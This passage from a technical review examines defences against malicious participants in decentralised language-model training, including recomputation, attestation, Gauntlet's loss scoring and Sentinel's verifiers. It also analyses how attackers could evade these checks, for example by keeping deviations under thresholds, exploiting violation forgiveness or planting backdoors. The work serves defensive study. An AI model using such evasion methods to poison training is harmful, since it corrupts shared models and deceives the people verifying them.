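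Arun and colleagues also discuss a method by Srivastava and colleagues (2024) that calculates with extra precision and records how the first machine rounded its results. Training with this method took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as ordinary training for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but it produced 18 MB of rounding data at every step.

### Why the data has to be public

In BTARD, a validator knows exactly which examples its target had to use and can read them, along with their true labels, in the shared dataset. A gradient computed from false labels therefore doesn't match the one the validator recomputes. This lets BTARD catch label flipping, which often gets past detectors that only examine updates.

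In federated learning, a validator could repeat a hospital's work only if it received the patients' records, and in an open run that validator might be an attacker. Even with the records, a match would show only that the hospital had computed its update correctly from them, not that the labels were right. Recomputation would also miss a public dataset that someone had poisoned before training began, because every honest peer would compute the same harmful gradient and every check would pass.

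Private data also weakens the protection between checks. Gorbunov and colleagues cite a proof by He and colleagues that no training method can get its error below a certain minimum if honest participants' data differs and some participants are malicious, because the attackers can hide within the normal differences. This minimum grows with the share of attackers and with the square of the differences between honest gradients.

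### Hardware that vouches for its own software

Hardware attestation avoids both the repetition and the need to share data. A processor runs the training program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and signs a statement about which software it loaded. Other participants can verify the signature before they accept any work. The loss of throughput has fallen with newer GPUs, at least when they run finished models. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) measured losses of 17.7 and 21.1 per cent for two language models. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found a loss of only 1 to 3 per cent on the newer B200 with careful configuration, but 30 to 40 per cent with standard software settings. It also found that the loss depends on how much encrypted data passes between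 GPUs, so these figures may not apply to training on several GPUs.

*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) points out that the GPU also needs a host processor with its own protected environment, and that the H100 doesn't encrypt its memory or its direct links to other GPUs. The B100 encrypts both. In 2025, NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs were the only widely available accelerators with this protection, but most of the machines in the Agora run had consumer GPUs. Attestation also covers only the software, so a hospital would pass attestation even if its scans were mislabelled.

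## Scoring each contribution by its effect on the loss

A validator can apply an update to a copy of the model and measure whether its loss falls, without knowing how the sender produced the update. This allows a participant to train on extra data, which would benefit the model but fail a recomputation check, because recomputation requires everyone to do exactly the prescribed work.

Gauntlet is the main system of this kind. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues built it for open runs on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own tokens, and describe it in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025). Anyone can join such a run without approval as a peer, which Bittensor calls a miner. A validator scores the peers, and the scores determine how much each peer earns and whose updates enter the model.

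### The loss score

The validator tests a peer's update Δ by computing

LossScore = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D),

where θ is the current model, D is a random sample of the training data, β is a step size, and L is the loss. A positive score means that the update reduced the loss.

Suppose the current model has a loss of 3.000 on the sample. An honest update might reduce the loss to 2.996, for a score of 0.004. A free rider's update of all zeros leaves the loss at 3.000 and scores 0. An attacker who reverses an honest update might raise the loss to 3.004, for a score of −0.004. A limit on update size would accept all three updates.

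The validator uses a smaller step than the one used in training, because one peer's update is noisier than an average of many. Lidin and colleagues saw inconsistent rankings between peers with larger steps, which also make useful updates more likely to get negative scores.

Loss scores also fluctuate from round to round, even for a peer that works the same way every time. Rankings within one round are more reliable, and peers that processed more data usually ranked higher. Gauntlet therefore treats each round as a match between the evaluated peers and adjusts their ratings with OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games. The ratings carry over between rounds, so one lucky or unlucky sample has a limited effect.

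### Exposing copied work

Peers upload their updates to storage that everyone can read, so a peer can copy someone else's update and upload it before the deadline. One person can also register several times and upload the same update under each name. A copy reduces the loss as much as the original, so LossScore alone would reward it.

To prevent this, Gauntlet assigns each peer its own portion of data in every round, and the validator computes LossScore on both this portion and a random sample. Training on a text improves a model's predictions of that text more than of other text, so an honest update might score 0.006 on the assigned data and 0.004 on the random data. A copied update comes from training on another peer's data, so the copier's assigned data is effectively another random sample, and either score may be higher.

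The validator records +1 if the assigned data gave the higher score and −1 if the random data did, and keeps a moving average μ:

μ(new) = γμ + (1 − γ) · (±1),

where γ sets how slowly the average changes. The peer's overall score is μ multiplied by its rating. A copier's μ stays near zero, which cancels even an excellent rating. A single comparison proves little, since a copier gets +1 about half the time, but the chance of five in a row is only about 3 per cent.

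Someone with two identities might still cheat by training a single update on both assigned portions of data and uploading it twice, because each copy would lower the loss more on its assigned data than on other data. Gauntlet discourages people from splitting their machines among many identities by subtracting the lowest score from everyone's and squaring the result before dividing the reward. If, after the subtraction, one peer with ten GPUs had 10 points and ten peers with one GPU each had 1 point, the single peer would get 100 shares and the ten peers 10 shares between them. But squaring does not penalise a strong update that arrives twice, and Lidin and colleagues did not test this case.

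### Cheap checks on many peers

A full evaluation takes several passes through the model, so the validator does only a few per round. It runs three cheaper checks on a larger group:

- **Deadline.** The peer has to upload its update during a short window at the end of the round.
- **Format.** The update's tensors (the arrays of numbers that make up the model) must have the right dimensions and data types.
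- **Synchronisation.** The peer sends two values per tensor from its own copy of the model, and the validator compares them with the same values in its copy.

For the third check, the validator computes

SyncScore = (1 / αN) · Σ |θᵢ(validator) − θᵢ(peer)|,

where N is the number of values sent and α is the learning rate. In the first Gauntlet run, each round moved every parameter up or down by α, so the score roughly shows how many rounds the peer's copy is out of step. If α is 0.001 and the average gap is 0.004, the score is 4, which exceeds the limit of 3. This adds almost no communication. It is mainly useful against honest faults, because an attacker who has the correct model can report the correct values and still send a harmful update.

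Each failure multiplies μ by 0.75. Five failures reduce μ to about 24 per cent of its earlier value, and the overall score falls with it. The validator always includes the current contributors in these checks. A contributor whose score is twice the minimum needed to stay in the group drops out after three failures. Learn Bittensor's *τemplar*, a guide to the network that ran the first Gauntlet model, says that a round lasted 84 seconds, so three failures would take just over four minutes. The guide describes peers who do good work until they have a high score and then switch off their machines, which the missed deadlines quickly expose.

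### How long an attacker lasts

A peer that sends harmful updates on time and in the right format stays in the run until a full evaluation catches it. The validator in the first run fully evaluated five randomly chosen peers per round. With K peers, each waits an average of K/5 rounds between evaluations, which for 25 peers is five rounds, or seven minutes. Learn Bittensor puts the network at about 200 GPUs. If each had been a separate peer, the average wait would have been 40 rounds, or 56 minutes.

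Some peers wait much longer because the choice is random. With 25 peers, the chance that a given peer avoids evaluation for ten consecutive rounds is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. One bad result may also not be enough to remove a peer with a high rating. But newcomers start with a μ of zero, so an attacker has to do useful work before its updates count.

Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that a single bad update, such as one so large that it overwhelms all the others, can enter the model before the validator downgrades its sender. In their published algorithm, the validator tests an update using only the sign of each entry, as the training does after combining the updates. Multiplying an update by 1,000 changes no signs, so its LossScore stays the same. This appears to contradict their statement that badly scaled updates often score poorly.

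Someone attacked the live network in this way. According to Learn Bittensor, a participant discovered one Christmas Day that very large values could disrupt the entire run, and the developers spent 48 hours (about 2,000 rounds of 84 seconds) fixing the problem. The guide does not give the year or say whether the scoring identified the attacker.

Gauntlet divides every update by its length before combining them, so that each contributor has equal influence. In the earlier example with the values −36, 2 and 4, this leaves −1, 1 and 1. Their average is positive, so the parameter moves in the right direction. Lidin and colleagues chose this method because many robust aggregation rules are slow or hold back training. They report that it greatly reduced the impact of bad peers, but give no figures for this. They also report that it did not slow training in a simulation where everyone was honest.

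Even when all updates have equal length, an attacker can outweigh the honest peers on some parameters by concentrating its update on them. Suppose a model has a million parameters and 14 honest peers spread their updates evenly. After normalisation, each entry in an honest update has size 0.001, so the honest peers together contribute at most 0.014 to any parameter. An attacker could send 0.015 for about 4,400 parameters and zero for the rest, which would let it control the direction those 4,400 move. This example ignores the compression that real runs use. Each parameter still moves by only α per round, so one such update does little harm, but 40 rounds of them might do more.

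### Results with 1.2 billion parameters

The first run trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters for 20,000 rounds, combining updates from the 15 highest-scoring peers in each round. Lidin and colleagues compared it with ordinary training on 15 machines for the same number of steps. The two models scored nearly the same on three standard tests: 51.0 per cent each on HellaSwag (completing descriptions of everyday situations), 71.4 against 71.9 per cent on PIQA (practical reasoning), and 59.2 against 58.9 per cent on ARC-Easy (school science).

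The comparison may favour Gauntlet, because its peers could process more data than the standard program required. They used an estimated 100 to 200 billion tokens, compared with 120 billion in the ordinary run. The Gauntlet run also learned faster in the first half, which Lidin and colleagues take as a sign that the rewards worked. They suggest that some peers tuned their settings to reduce the loss immediately, which may not be best for the model in the long term. By the end, the Gauntlet run's advantage had largely disappeared.

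A simulation tested the rating on one normal peer, one that trained on twice as much data, and one that had fallen three rounds behind. The rating quickly separated the three. But none of them was malicious, so the simulation does not show how well Gauntlet catches an attacker trying to avoid detection.

### Results with 72 billion parameters

Covenant-72B used Gauntlet with a different training method, in which peers completed 30 local steps before each upload. Each peer needed at least eight B200 GPUs, among the most powerful data-centre processors of the time. Training took about three months, with 6,190 rounds of just over 21 minutes each. Nearly all the data was web text, but the final phase used 14.2 billion tokens of higher-quality material, including instructions, code and mathematics.

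The table compares the finished model with two models of similar size trained in conventional data centres. ARC-Challenge contains harder school science questions, MMLU contains exam questions in many subjects, and WinoGrande tests whether the model can work out what a word in a sentence refers to.

| | Covenant-72B | LLM360 K2 (65B) | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
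| ARC-Challenge | 56.8% | 53.8% | 57.4% |
| MMLU | 67.1% | 65.5% | 65.6% |
| HellaSwag | 80.6% | 82.9% | 84.3% |
| WinoGrande | 75.9% | 76.4% | 80.4% |

These are good results for an open run, although the models trained on different data. Covenant-72B scored only 62.5 per cent on MMLU before the final phase, so its lead on that benchmark depends on the better data used in that phase. Llama 2 also dates from 2023. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, describes Covenant-72B as a model that would have pleased people in 2023 or 2024 but might seem old-fashioned in 2026.

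An average of 24.4 peers submitted updates in each round, and the validator used an average of 16.9. The share it left out, about 31 per cent, doesn't measure the share of attackers, because the run accepted at most 20 contributors per round and would have had to leave out several even if all were honest. Since the validator used fewer than 20 on average, it probably also rejected some submissions when there was still room. Lidin and colleagues give failed checks, low quality and suspected copying as reasons, but don't say how often each occurred.

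Neither report gives the number of attackers, or Gauntlet's precision or recall. The good final models show that any attacks did not ruin the training, but they don't show whether the validator caught many attackers or the run had hardly any. In Covenant-72B, the cost of eight B200s probably deterred many would-be attackers, since a peer needed real computing power to earn a place among the contributors.

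### What validation costs

Lidin and colleagues do not report how much computing their validators used, but it can be roughly estimated. In each round of the Covenant-72B run, a peer trained on 30 batches of 192 texts, and training on a text takes about three times as much computation as measuring its loss. The validator measures the loss before and after the update, on both assigned and random data. If each of these four measurements used 192 texts, scoring one peer would take 4 / (30 × 3), or about 4 per cent, of the computation needed to repeat its training. Scoring five of the 24.4 peers per round would add about 1 per cent to the run's total computing. The validator can do this while the peers train, but it needs enough GPU memory for the whole model.

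In practice, validators sometimes ran out of memory and participants then fell out of sync, according to *Checkpoint-One*, a progress report by Covenant AI, the organisation behind the run. In the Gauntlet design, the validator with the largest stake (tokens that it risks losing if it misbehaves) publishes both the list of selected peers and the saved models that newcomers start from. All the peers depend on this validator, so a fault in it can interrupt the run, and if it is dishonest, it could let harmful updates in.

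Bittensor allows several validators to score the same peers, but validators can cheat too. Learn Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* describes validators that copy other validators' published scores instead of evaluating peers themselves. Five validators may then agree because one evaluated the peers and the other four copied its scores. Bittensor offers Commit Reveal, in which validators commit to their scores before revealing them.

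### Gaming the rewards

There appears to be no public record of a participant who profitably fooled LossScore. The Christmas attack was sabotage, and Learn Bittensor describes copying and coasting on past work as problems but documents no particular cases. The lack of a record is weak evidence that the score is secure, because a successful cheat would have no reason to publish the method and the operators might not notice. LossScore also cannot detect harm that does not raise the loss, such as a well-made backdoor.

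Participants have reportedly gamed related reward systems. After the 72B run, Covenant AI started Crusades, a competition to optimise training. TAO Daily's *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?* explains that the organisers paid only the top participant and withheld all rewards if they detected gaming. According to TAO Daily's *Covenant AI’s TGIF Recap*, participants broke the first version within a day and the organisers had to replace it. Crusades did not use LossScore, but it shows how quickly paid participants look for weaknesses.

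Connito AI, another project that pays people to train models, uses a rule similar to LossScore. It rewards updates in proportion to how much they lower the loss and gives nothing for updates that raise it. Participants have to commit to an update before they can see anyone else's, which makes copying much harder. Several participants compete to train each part of the model, and Connito AI reports that they still chose parts strategically, crowding into those that customers were most likely to want. Connito AI says it also erases a participant's score history when the identity changes owner, so that nobody can sell a good reputation to an attacker.

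### When each participant holds only part of the model

Gauntlet can test one peer at a time because each peer sends an update for the whole model. In pipeline training, the loss depends on everyone who processed a batch, so it is unclear who caused a bad result. Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025) propose a method called CLASP for this case in *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)*. IOTA, which also runs on Bittensor, replaced a contest in which every participant trained a complete model. The winner took all the rewards, which encouraged participants to keep good models to themselves.

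In CLASP, a central coordinator sends each batch along a random path, with one participant per layer, and records the path and the resulting loss. A validator then calculates the average loss of the batches each participant handled. A participant who sends corrupted activations should have an unusually high average.

Quinque and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation of five layers and five participants per layer. A normal batch has a loss of 4.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a malicious participant raises both by 10 per cent. With one attacker, the averages would come out as follows:

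- The attacker's batches have an average loss of 4.95.
- Honest participants in other layers share a fifth of their batches with the attacker, so their average is 4.59.
- Honest participants in the attacker's own layer never share a batch with it, so their average stays at 4.5.

With 20 batches per participant, or 100 in total, random variation in each average would be about 0.05, so the attacker would stand out. A more careful attacker who raised the loss by 1 per cent would have an average of 4.545. Separating that from 4.5 with similar confidence would take about 2,000 batches per participant, because a gap a tenth as large needs 100 times as many batches. The corrupted activations would keep affecting the model in the meantime. If attackers controlled an entire layer, every path would include one of them, so comparing participants within that layer would no longer help.

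The simulation draws random losses instead of training a model, so it provides little evidence of how CLASP would perform in a real run. The method assumes that participants in different layers do not collude and that those in the last layer, who calculate the losses, report them accurately. Quinque and colleagues suggest having validators recalculate some of the losses.

IOTA's first release does not include CLASP. In that version, a validator repeats part of a randomly chosen participant's work and compares the activations. Participants do not know when a validator is watching, and they earn a fixed amount for each batch they process. This check loses Gauntlet's main advantage, which is that participants can look for better ways to train, because the results of anyone who found one would no longer match the validator's.

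IOTA also checks the averaging of weights within each layer. It divides the weights into one piece for each pair of participants, and both members of the pair average that piece. With 50 participants, there are 1,225 pieces. In a simulation with ten cheats, the cheats disagreed with their partners far more often than honest participants did. Two cheats who share a piece could agree on a false result, but ten cheats could affect at most 45 of the 1,225 pieces this way. The check only shows whether participants averaged the weights correctly, and the weights may already contain the effects of corrupted activations.

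*Cloud-native and Distributed Systems for Efficient and Scalable Large Language Models* (2026), a research agenda, still lists real-time attribution that works despite malicious participants as future research.

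## Monitoring the signals between parts of a split model

In a pipeline, each participant, or worker, passes its output to the next within moments, so a validator has no separate update to collect and test. Sentinel, a system by Dolatabadi and colleagues, instead routes everything that passes between stages through verifiers, which are machines controlled by the organiser of the run. A verifier compares each worker's activations and gradients with what workers at the same stage have recently sent. It does not repeat the workers' computation or need a GPU.

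### How one bad worker makes others look guilty

A verifier can compare workers that hold copies of the same pipeline stage, but it cannot replace their outputs with a median, the way robust aggregation replaces updates. In data parallelism, every update estimates the best change to the shared parameters, so the median of eight updates is still usable. The copies of a pipeline stage process different text at the same time. If one is processing a recipe and another a court ruling, the median of their activations represents neither text, and the next stage could not continue from it. Sentinel therefore uses an average only as a reference and passes on each worker's own output.

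Corruption can also grow as it passes through the model. Suppose the alarm threshold is 1 and a malicious worker at stage 3 adds a deviation of 0.6. If each later stage enlarges the deviation by 30 per cent, it reaches 0.78 at stage 4 and 1.01 at stage 5, so the verifier flags the honest worker at stage 5 instead of the malicious one at stage 3. False gradients cause the same problem as they pass backwards through the stages.

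False activations usually spread further than false gradients. They affect every later stage in the forward pass and the gradients of all stages in the backward pass, while false gradients affect only the stages before the attacker.

### Comparing a signal with the recent average

For each stage, the verifier keeps an exponential moving average, which gives recent steps more weight than older ones:

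m(t) = β · m(t−1) + (1 − β) · h(t),

where h(t) is the average of the activations that the stage's workers sent at step t. Dolatabadi and colleagues set β to 0.9 for activations and keep a separate average for gradients with β at 0.8. If the moving average for one value is 10 and the workers now send 12 on average, it rises only to 10.2. The verifier leaves out any signals that it flags.

Comparing workers only with the current step's average kept recall at 100 per cent, but precision fell to 23 per cent and the final loss rose to 6.25, compared with about 3.8 for an undisturbed run. A likely reason is that the attackers' own signals make up a large part of the current average when a stage has only eight workers.

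Sentinel measures the distance between a signal and the moving average in four ways:

- The mean absolute difference averages the gaps between corresponding values.
- The normalised Euclidean distance rescales both signals to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averages the squared gaps.
- The sign flip ratio is the share of values whose sign differs from the sign in the moving average.
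- The sliced Wasserstein distance projects both signals onto random directions and measures how far the projected values would have to move to match.

For example, suppose the moving average is (2, −1, 3, −4). If a worker sends ten times these values, the signs and the rescaled pattern stay the same, so the sign flip ratio and the normalised distance are both 0. The mean absolute difference is 22.5, so the change can be detected from this measure. If the worker reverses all the signs instead, the sign flip ratio is 1, its maximum.

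In a test with a mixture of attacks, precision was 84 per cent with all four measures together and 71 per cent with the mean absolute difference alone. Precision rose even though a worker fails if any one measure is out of bounds, which gives honest workers more ways to fail. This is probably because attackers that a single measure misses stay in the run and can make honest workers look guilty.

### Setting the threshold

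The verifier collects the distances of signals that it accepted during the last 100 steps. It finds their quartiles q₁, q₂ and q₃, which divide the sorted distances into four equal groups, and flags a worker whose distance Γ satisfies

|Γ − q₂| ≥ k · (q₃ − q₁).

The difference q₃ − q₁ is the interquartile range. Unlike a standard deviation, it hardly changes when there are a few extreme values. If the quartiles are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.2 and k is 1.5, the verifier accepts distances between 0.55 and 1.45. It also rejects distances that are too small, which can occur when a lazy worker simply returns the moving average.

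The conventional value of k, 1.5, would flag about 4 per cent of honest distances if they followed a normal distribution. Sentinel therefore widens or narrows the limits until the share of recent distances outside them is close to a target. In the main experiments, the target was 0.01 per cent for activations and 0.1 per cent for gradients. Eight workers produce only 800 distances in 100 steps, so either target is met only if every recent distance lies within the limits.

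If more than half of a stage's workers fail the verifier's check at once, the verifier treats this as a change in training itself and updates its average as usual. This protects honest workers when training shifts suddenly for natural reasons, but attackers might exploit it. If three of eight workers are attackers and all three fail the check, two simultaneous false alarms would bring the total to five and trigger the rule.

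### Tracing the corruption to its source

When a verifier flags a worker's activations, it alerts the verifiers at later stages, which mark the batch as tainted, stop using it to judge workers and leave it out of their averages. The batch still travels to the end of the pipeline. During the backward pass, the verifiers replace its gradients with the moving average of earlier gradients, so the model does not learn from the corrupted values. If the corruption begins in the gradients, the verifiers make the same replacement for the earlier stages. The workers see ordinary traffic throughout, so the attacker sees no sign of detection.

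Tainting only works once a verifier has noticed the corruption. In the earlier example, the deviation of 0.6 at stage 3 was not flagged, so the worker at stage 5 would still be blamed. Sentinel's violation counter gives that worker some protection, because it takes five violations to ban a worker, and 100 consecutive clean steps cancel one violation. But an attacker whose deviations stay just below the detection threshold could keep adding violations to honest workers' records.

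### How many false alarms an honest worker can survive

Even without attackers, an honest worker can be removed if false alarms are too frequent. Suppose false alarms are independent and occur at 1 per cent of steps. The worker then collects a violation every 100 steps on average, but takes an average of 173 steps to achieve the 100 clean steps in a row that cancel one. Its violation count therefore tends to rise. At 0.5 per cent, Sentinel cancels violations faster than they occur, so the count tends to fall. The two rates balance at about 0.7 per cent.

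The last column of the table gives the average time before an honest worker, starting from zero, reaches five violations.

| False alarms per step | Steps per violation | Steps per forgiven violation | Steps until an honest worker's ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 173 | about 880 |
| 0.5% | 200 | 130 | about 6,200 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 105 | about 10 million |

At a false-alarm rate of 0.5 per cent per step, a run of 100,000 steps would therefore lose most of its honest workers, despite the downward drift. The margin is also smaller than the targets suggest, because they apply to each measure separately. Sentinel checks each worker on four measures for activations and four for gradients, and if these were independent, the main targets would add up to about 0.44 per cent per step. The measures overlap, which lowers the total, and Sentinel can also keep a minimum distance between the limits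 and the median. But real false alarms may cluster, for example when a worker receives several unusual texts in a row, and five close together are enough for a ban.

An attacker could also exploit forgiveness by committing one mild violation, behaving well for 100 steps and then repeating the pattern. In 4,000 steps, it could send about 40 corrupted signals without its violation count ever exceeding one. Sentinel would replace the gradients for each of those batches, so the main harm would be wasted work.

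### Results with 128 workers

The main experiments trained a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. The model was split into 16 stages with eight copies each, for a total of 128 workers, all simulated on data-centre GPUs. At each stage open to attackers, two of the eight workers were malicious, and the attackers started a quarter at a time. Each run lasted 5,000 steps, and verification began after the first 1,000.

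The table shows results for C4, a collection of web text. Without an attack, the final loss was 3.82.

| False signal | Precision | Recall | Average steps until ban | Final loss with Sentinel | Final loss without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations: all zeros | 100% | 100% | 6.5 | 3.81 | 11.76 |
| Activations: all signs reversed | 100% | 100% | 6.4 | 3.82 | 4.11 |
| Activations: 30% of signs flipped | 89% | 100% | 70.9 | 3.84 | 4.57 |
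| Activations: 100 steps old | 89% | 100% | 13.2 | 3.84 | 7.68 |
| Activations: added noise | 85% | 92% | 14.6 | 3.83 | 3.89 |
| Gradients: random numbers | 100% | 100% | 1.0 | 3.82 | 9.60 |
| Gradients: 100 steps old | 100% | 100% | 7.3 | 3.83 | 10.16 |
| Gradients: noise within the normal spread | 100% | 79% | 229.7 | 3.95 | 4.17 |
| Gradients: all signs reversed | 0% | 0% | never | 3.89 | 3.89 |
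| Gradients: 1% of signs flipped | 0% | 0% | never | 3.99 | 3.98 |

Sentinel banned most activation attackers after about 6.5 steps. Five violations in a row would take five steps, so a few violations must have gone uncounted. One possible reason is that a verifier doesn't judge an attacker when another attacker upstream has already corrupted the batch.

Attackers who sent random gradients were banned after one step. Genuine gradients are orders of magnitude smaller than activations, so ordinary random numbers exceed the limit more than a hundredfold. Attackers who sent noise designed to stay within the normal spread of gradients took much longer to catch, between 102 and 230 steps on average depending on the strength of the noise, and between a fifth and a quarter of them were never caught.

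The results on two other text collections were similar, except that precision was only 51 per cent on FineWeb when attackers flipped the signs of 10 per cent of the activations. Sentinel caught every attacker but banned nearly as many honest workers.

In a harder test, three of the eight workers at each open stage were malicious, each using a randomly chosen attack. On C4, precision was 83.7 per cent and recall 92.3 per cent. With 13 open stages, this corresponds to catching 36 of 39 attackers and wrongly banning 7 of 65 honest workers. Bans on C4 took 78 steps on average, compared with 53 and 66 on the other two collections. Despite this delay, the final loss on C4 was 3.83, almost the same as without an attack.

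### Do missed attacks matter?

The table shows that attacks that would have ruined the model, with losses of 7 or more, were nearly always caught, and that none of the completely missed attacks did comparable damage. This supports a weaker claim than the one Dolatabadi and colleagues make, which is that attackers who escape detection have a negligible effect on training.

But the missed attacks did some harm. On C4, Sentinel failed to detect four kinds of gradient attack, and the final loss in those runs was between 3.89 and 3.99, compared with a baseline of 3.82. A loss of 3.82 is equivalent to choosing the next token from 46 equally likely options, and a loss of 3.99 to choosing from 54. Chance does not explain the gap, since repeating two other attack tests with five random seeds gave standard deviations of only 0.004 and 0.008. In a similar test, a model with 1.2 billion parameters reached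 a loss of 3.72, so the worst missed attack raised the loss by more than doubling the model's size lowered it.

Sentinel made almost no difference in these four cases. The noisy gradients also left a loss of about 3.95, even though Sentinel eventually banned most of the senders.

The researchers support their claim with a proof that undetected attackers can move the result only by an amount proportional to the threshold. The proof assumes a fixed threshold, while the real one changes during training. The proof also multiplies the effect of a corruption by a factor that depends on every later stage. If each stage can enlarge a change by 30 per cent, that factor is almost 14 after ten stages, so the proven limit can still allow a large effect.

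The proof also wrongly assumes that any corruption that escapes detection must be small. It shows only the converse, that a small corruption changes the measured distance only slightly and can therefore escape detection. Suppose the moving average of one value is 10 and an honest worker would send 13. An attacker could send 7, which is also 3 away from the average, so the mean absolute difference would be the same even though the value would be wrong by 6.

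The same effect may explain why Sentinel missed the reversed gradients. If gradients fluctuate around zero, their moving average is close to zero, and a reversed gradient is about as far from it as the original. About half the signs in an honest gradient would already differ from the signs in the average, so reversing them all would leave the sign flip ratio near one half. Activations have a more stable pattern, which would make a reversal easy to detect.

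### Larger models and attackers who know the method

The largest test trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 176 workers, under a mixture of activation attacks. Precision was 94.9 per cent but recall only 68.6 per cent, so nearly a third of the attackers stayed in the run. The final loss was 3.71, against 3.67 without an attack. The run lasted only 5,000 steps, far fewer than a useful model of that size needs, so it gives little information about what the remaining attackers might do over several weeks.

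In a test with a 1.2-billion-parameter model and 64 workers, Sentinel had a precision of 37.5 per cent against workers that sent old activations again. Recall was 100 per cent, and bans took 67 steps on average. Three of the eight workers at each open stage were attackers, so a detector that accused everyone would have had the same precision and recall. Dolatabadi and colleagues acknowledge that this result needs improvement and say they did little tuning for the larger model. The false-alarm target for gradients was 50 times as high as in the main test, at 5 per cent, but this cannot fully explain the low precision, because Sentinel accused no honest workers in the same setup when the attackers sent random activations.

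Sentinel detected none of the added noise in the 1.2-billion test, although the loss was only about 0.015 higher than when it caught a random-value attack. In a test with 256 workers, it caught 26 per cent of the attackers using added noise, and the gap in loss was larger, with a final loss of 3.98 compared with 3.90.

The researchers also tested an adaptive attacker that knew β and kept its own moving average. It sent an older version of this average, shifted slightly in a chosen direction and mixed with random noise. Without verification, the attack raised the loss to 7.78. Sentinel caught every attacker and banned no honest workers, whether the attackers altered activations or gradients.

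This is encouraging, but the attacker was not especially careful. A moving average contains little information about the text in the current batch, so sending it in place of the correct activations disrupts training almost as much as sending random numbers. A more dangerous attacker would start from the correct activations and change them while preserving the four distances, or space out its violations so that Sentinel clears them.

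Attackers are also harder to detect when they coordinate. Sentinel still worked well when up to 60 per cent of the attackers acted together, but above that, false accusations increased significantly.

### What Sentinel takes for granted

The verifiers have to be honest, because they see and pass on every signal. A dishonest verifier could corrupt the training or ban any worker. The experiments also gave the first stage and the last two stages to honest workers. The first stage receives the text and the end of the pipeline computes the loss, so an attacker at either end could falsify the data or the labels before Sentinel had anything reliable to check.

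Only honest workers can take part in the warm-up, when the verifiers learn what normal signals look like. When verification started before step 1,000, Sentinel caught most attackers but also accused many honest workers, because signals change quickly at the start of training. Dolatabadi and colleagues suggest that the organiser run one copy of the model during the warm-up and then open seven more copies to the public. If speed is proportional to the number of copies, 1,000 warm-up steps would take as long as 8,000 later ones. The warm-up would take two thirds of the time in a run of 5,000 steps, but only about 7 per cent in a run of 100,000.

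Each stage also needs an honest majority, which is harder to ensure than an honest majority in the whole run. If the organiser assigns workers at random, Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that every stage has an honest majority with probability at least 1 − ε as long as the number of attackers b satisfies

b ≤ dp/2 − p · √((d/2) · ln(p/ε)),

where p is the number of stages and d the number of workers at each. With 16 stages, 100 workers at each and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the limit is 528 attackers, or a third of the workers. With eight workers per stage, as in the main experiments, the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing.

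The experiments avoided this problem by placing the same number of attackers at every open stage. If each worker at the 13 open stages instead had a 25 per cent chance of being malicious, there would be about a 79 per cent chance that attackers made up at least half of the workers at one or more stages. Small stages are therefore risky even when most participants are honest.

Sentinel does not check the averaging of gradients or weights between copies of a stage, so a worker could send correct activations and still corrupt the average. Robust aggregation could protect this part of training, and Dolatabadi and colleagues tried Sentinel with two robust rules, Krum and Bulyan. The final losses were 3.87 and 3.88, slightly worse than the 3.83 of Sentinel alone under the same kinds of attack. The test shows that the defences can run together, but it did not include an attack on the average, because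 the attackers altered only activations and their gradients. Backdoors are also outside Sentinel's scope, although *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* reports that a malicious node within the pipeline can plant one.

### Cost compared with duplication

A verifier's work grows only in proportion to the size of the signals it handles. The verifier also doesn't need results to match exactly, so honest workers can use different GPUs without the slower arithmetic that hash comparisons require.

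Dolatabadi and colleagues designed Sentinel to work with SWARM, whose relay machines already carry every batch from stage to stage and can double as verifiers. For a model with 4 billion parameters, they estimate that renting a verifier from Amazon's cloud service would cost $0.154 an hour, compared with $1.212 for a GPU worker. At these prices, the 32 verifiers in their SWARM test would cost about 3 per cent as much as the 128 workers, and the run would need most of that verifier capacity for relaying even without verification.

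The SWARM test ran on cloud machines that Amazon could withdraw at any time, so it was closer to real conditions than the simulations. Three of eight workers at each open stage were malicious. Training broke down without verification but continued normally with it. Each verifier kept its own moving averages and shared them with the others only once, at the end of the warm-up.

A table by Dolatabadi and colleagues lists a training speed of 12,966 tokens per second for Sentinel and 6,483 for the duplication that Lu and colleagues proposed. Dolatabadi and colleagues describe the comparison as conceptual, and the second figure is exactly half the first, so they appear to have assumed that duplication halves the speed rather than measured it. That assumption is reasonable for a fixed group of machines. The same table gives duplication perfect precision and recall, against 91.9 and 87.2 per cent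 for Sentinel, so Sentinel's extra speed comes with more missed attackers and some wrongful bans.

Those bans also reduce the available computing power. In the C4 test with mixed attacks, Sentinel removed about 43 of the 104 workers at the open stages. Dolatabadi and colleagues expect newcomers to replace them in a real run, but each newcomer could be another attacker, or a banned one returning under a new identity.

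### Pluralis's public runs

Published descriptions of Pluralis's public runs give no sign that the company has used Sentinel in them. Its first large run, in September 2025, trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters on more than 1,700 GPUs. In *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, Snewin describes the only protection as a weak check that participants were running the right code. He lists verification at each stage as a later addition.

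The Agora run of May 2026 would have suited Sentinel well, because relay machines carried all activations between its seven stages. But in the documentation for Agora, Avraham and colleagues list defences against hostile participants as future work. Besides the gatekeeper's software check, the run relied on each worker's software to shut itself down if it found invalid values in its gradients or failed two of its last three averaging rounds. These rules remove faulty machines without a central monitor, but an attacker who altered the software could disable them.

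Pluralis then changed the design, which makes Sentinel harder to use. According to Pluralis Research's *What is Agora?*, participants in a September 2026 run with a 13-billion-parameter model sent batches directly to each other instead of through central relays. A trusted verifier would no longer see this traffic automatically. Workers could send the verifier a second copy of every signal, but this would roughly double their uploads between stages. They could instead check one another, but then Sentinel's assumption that its verifiers are honest would no longer be safe.

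## Checking generated text in decentralised reinforcement learning

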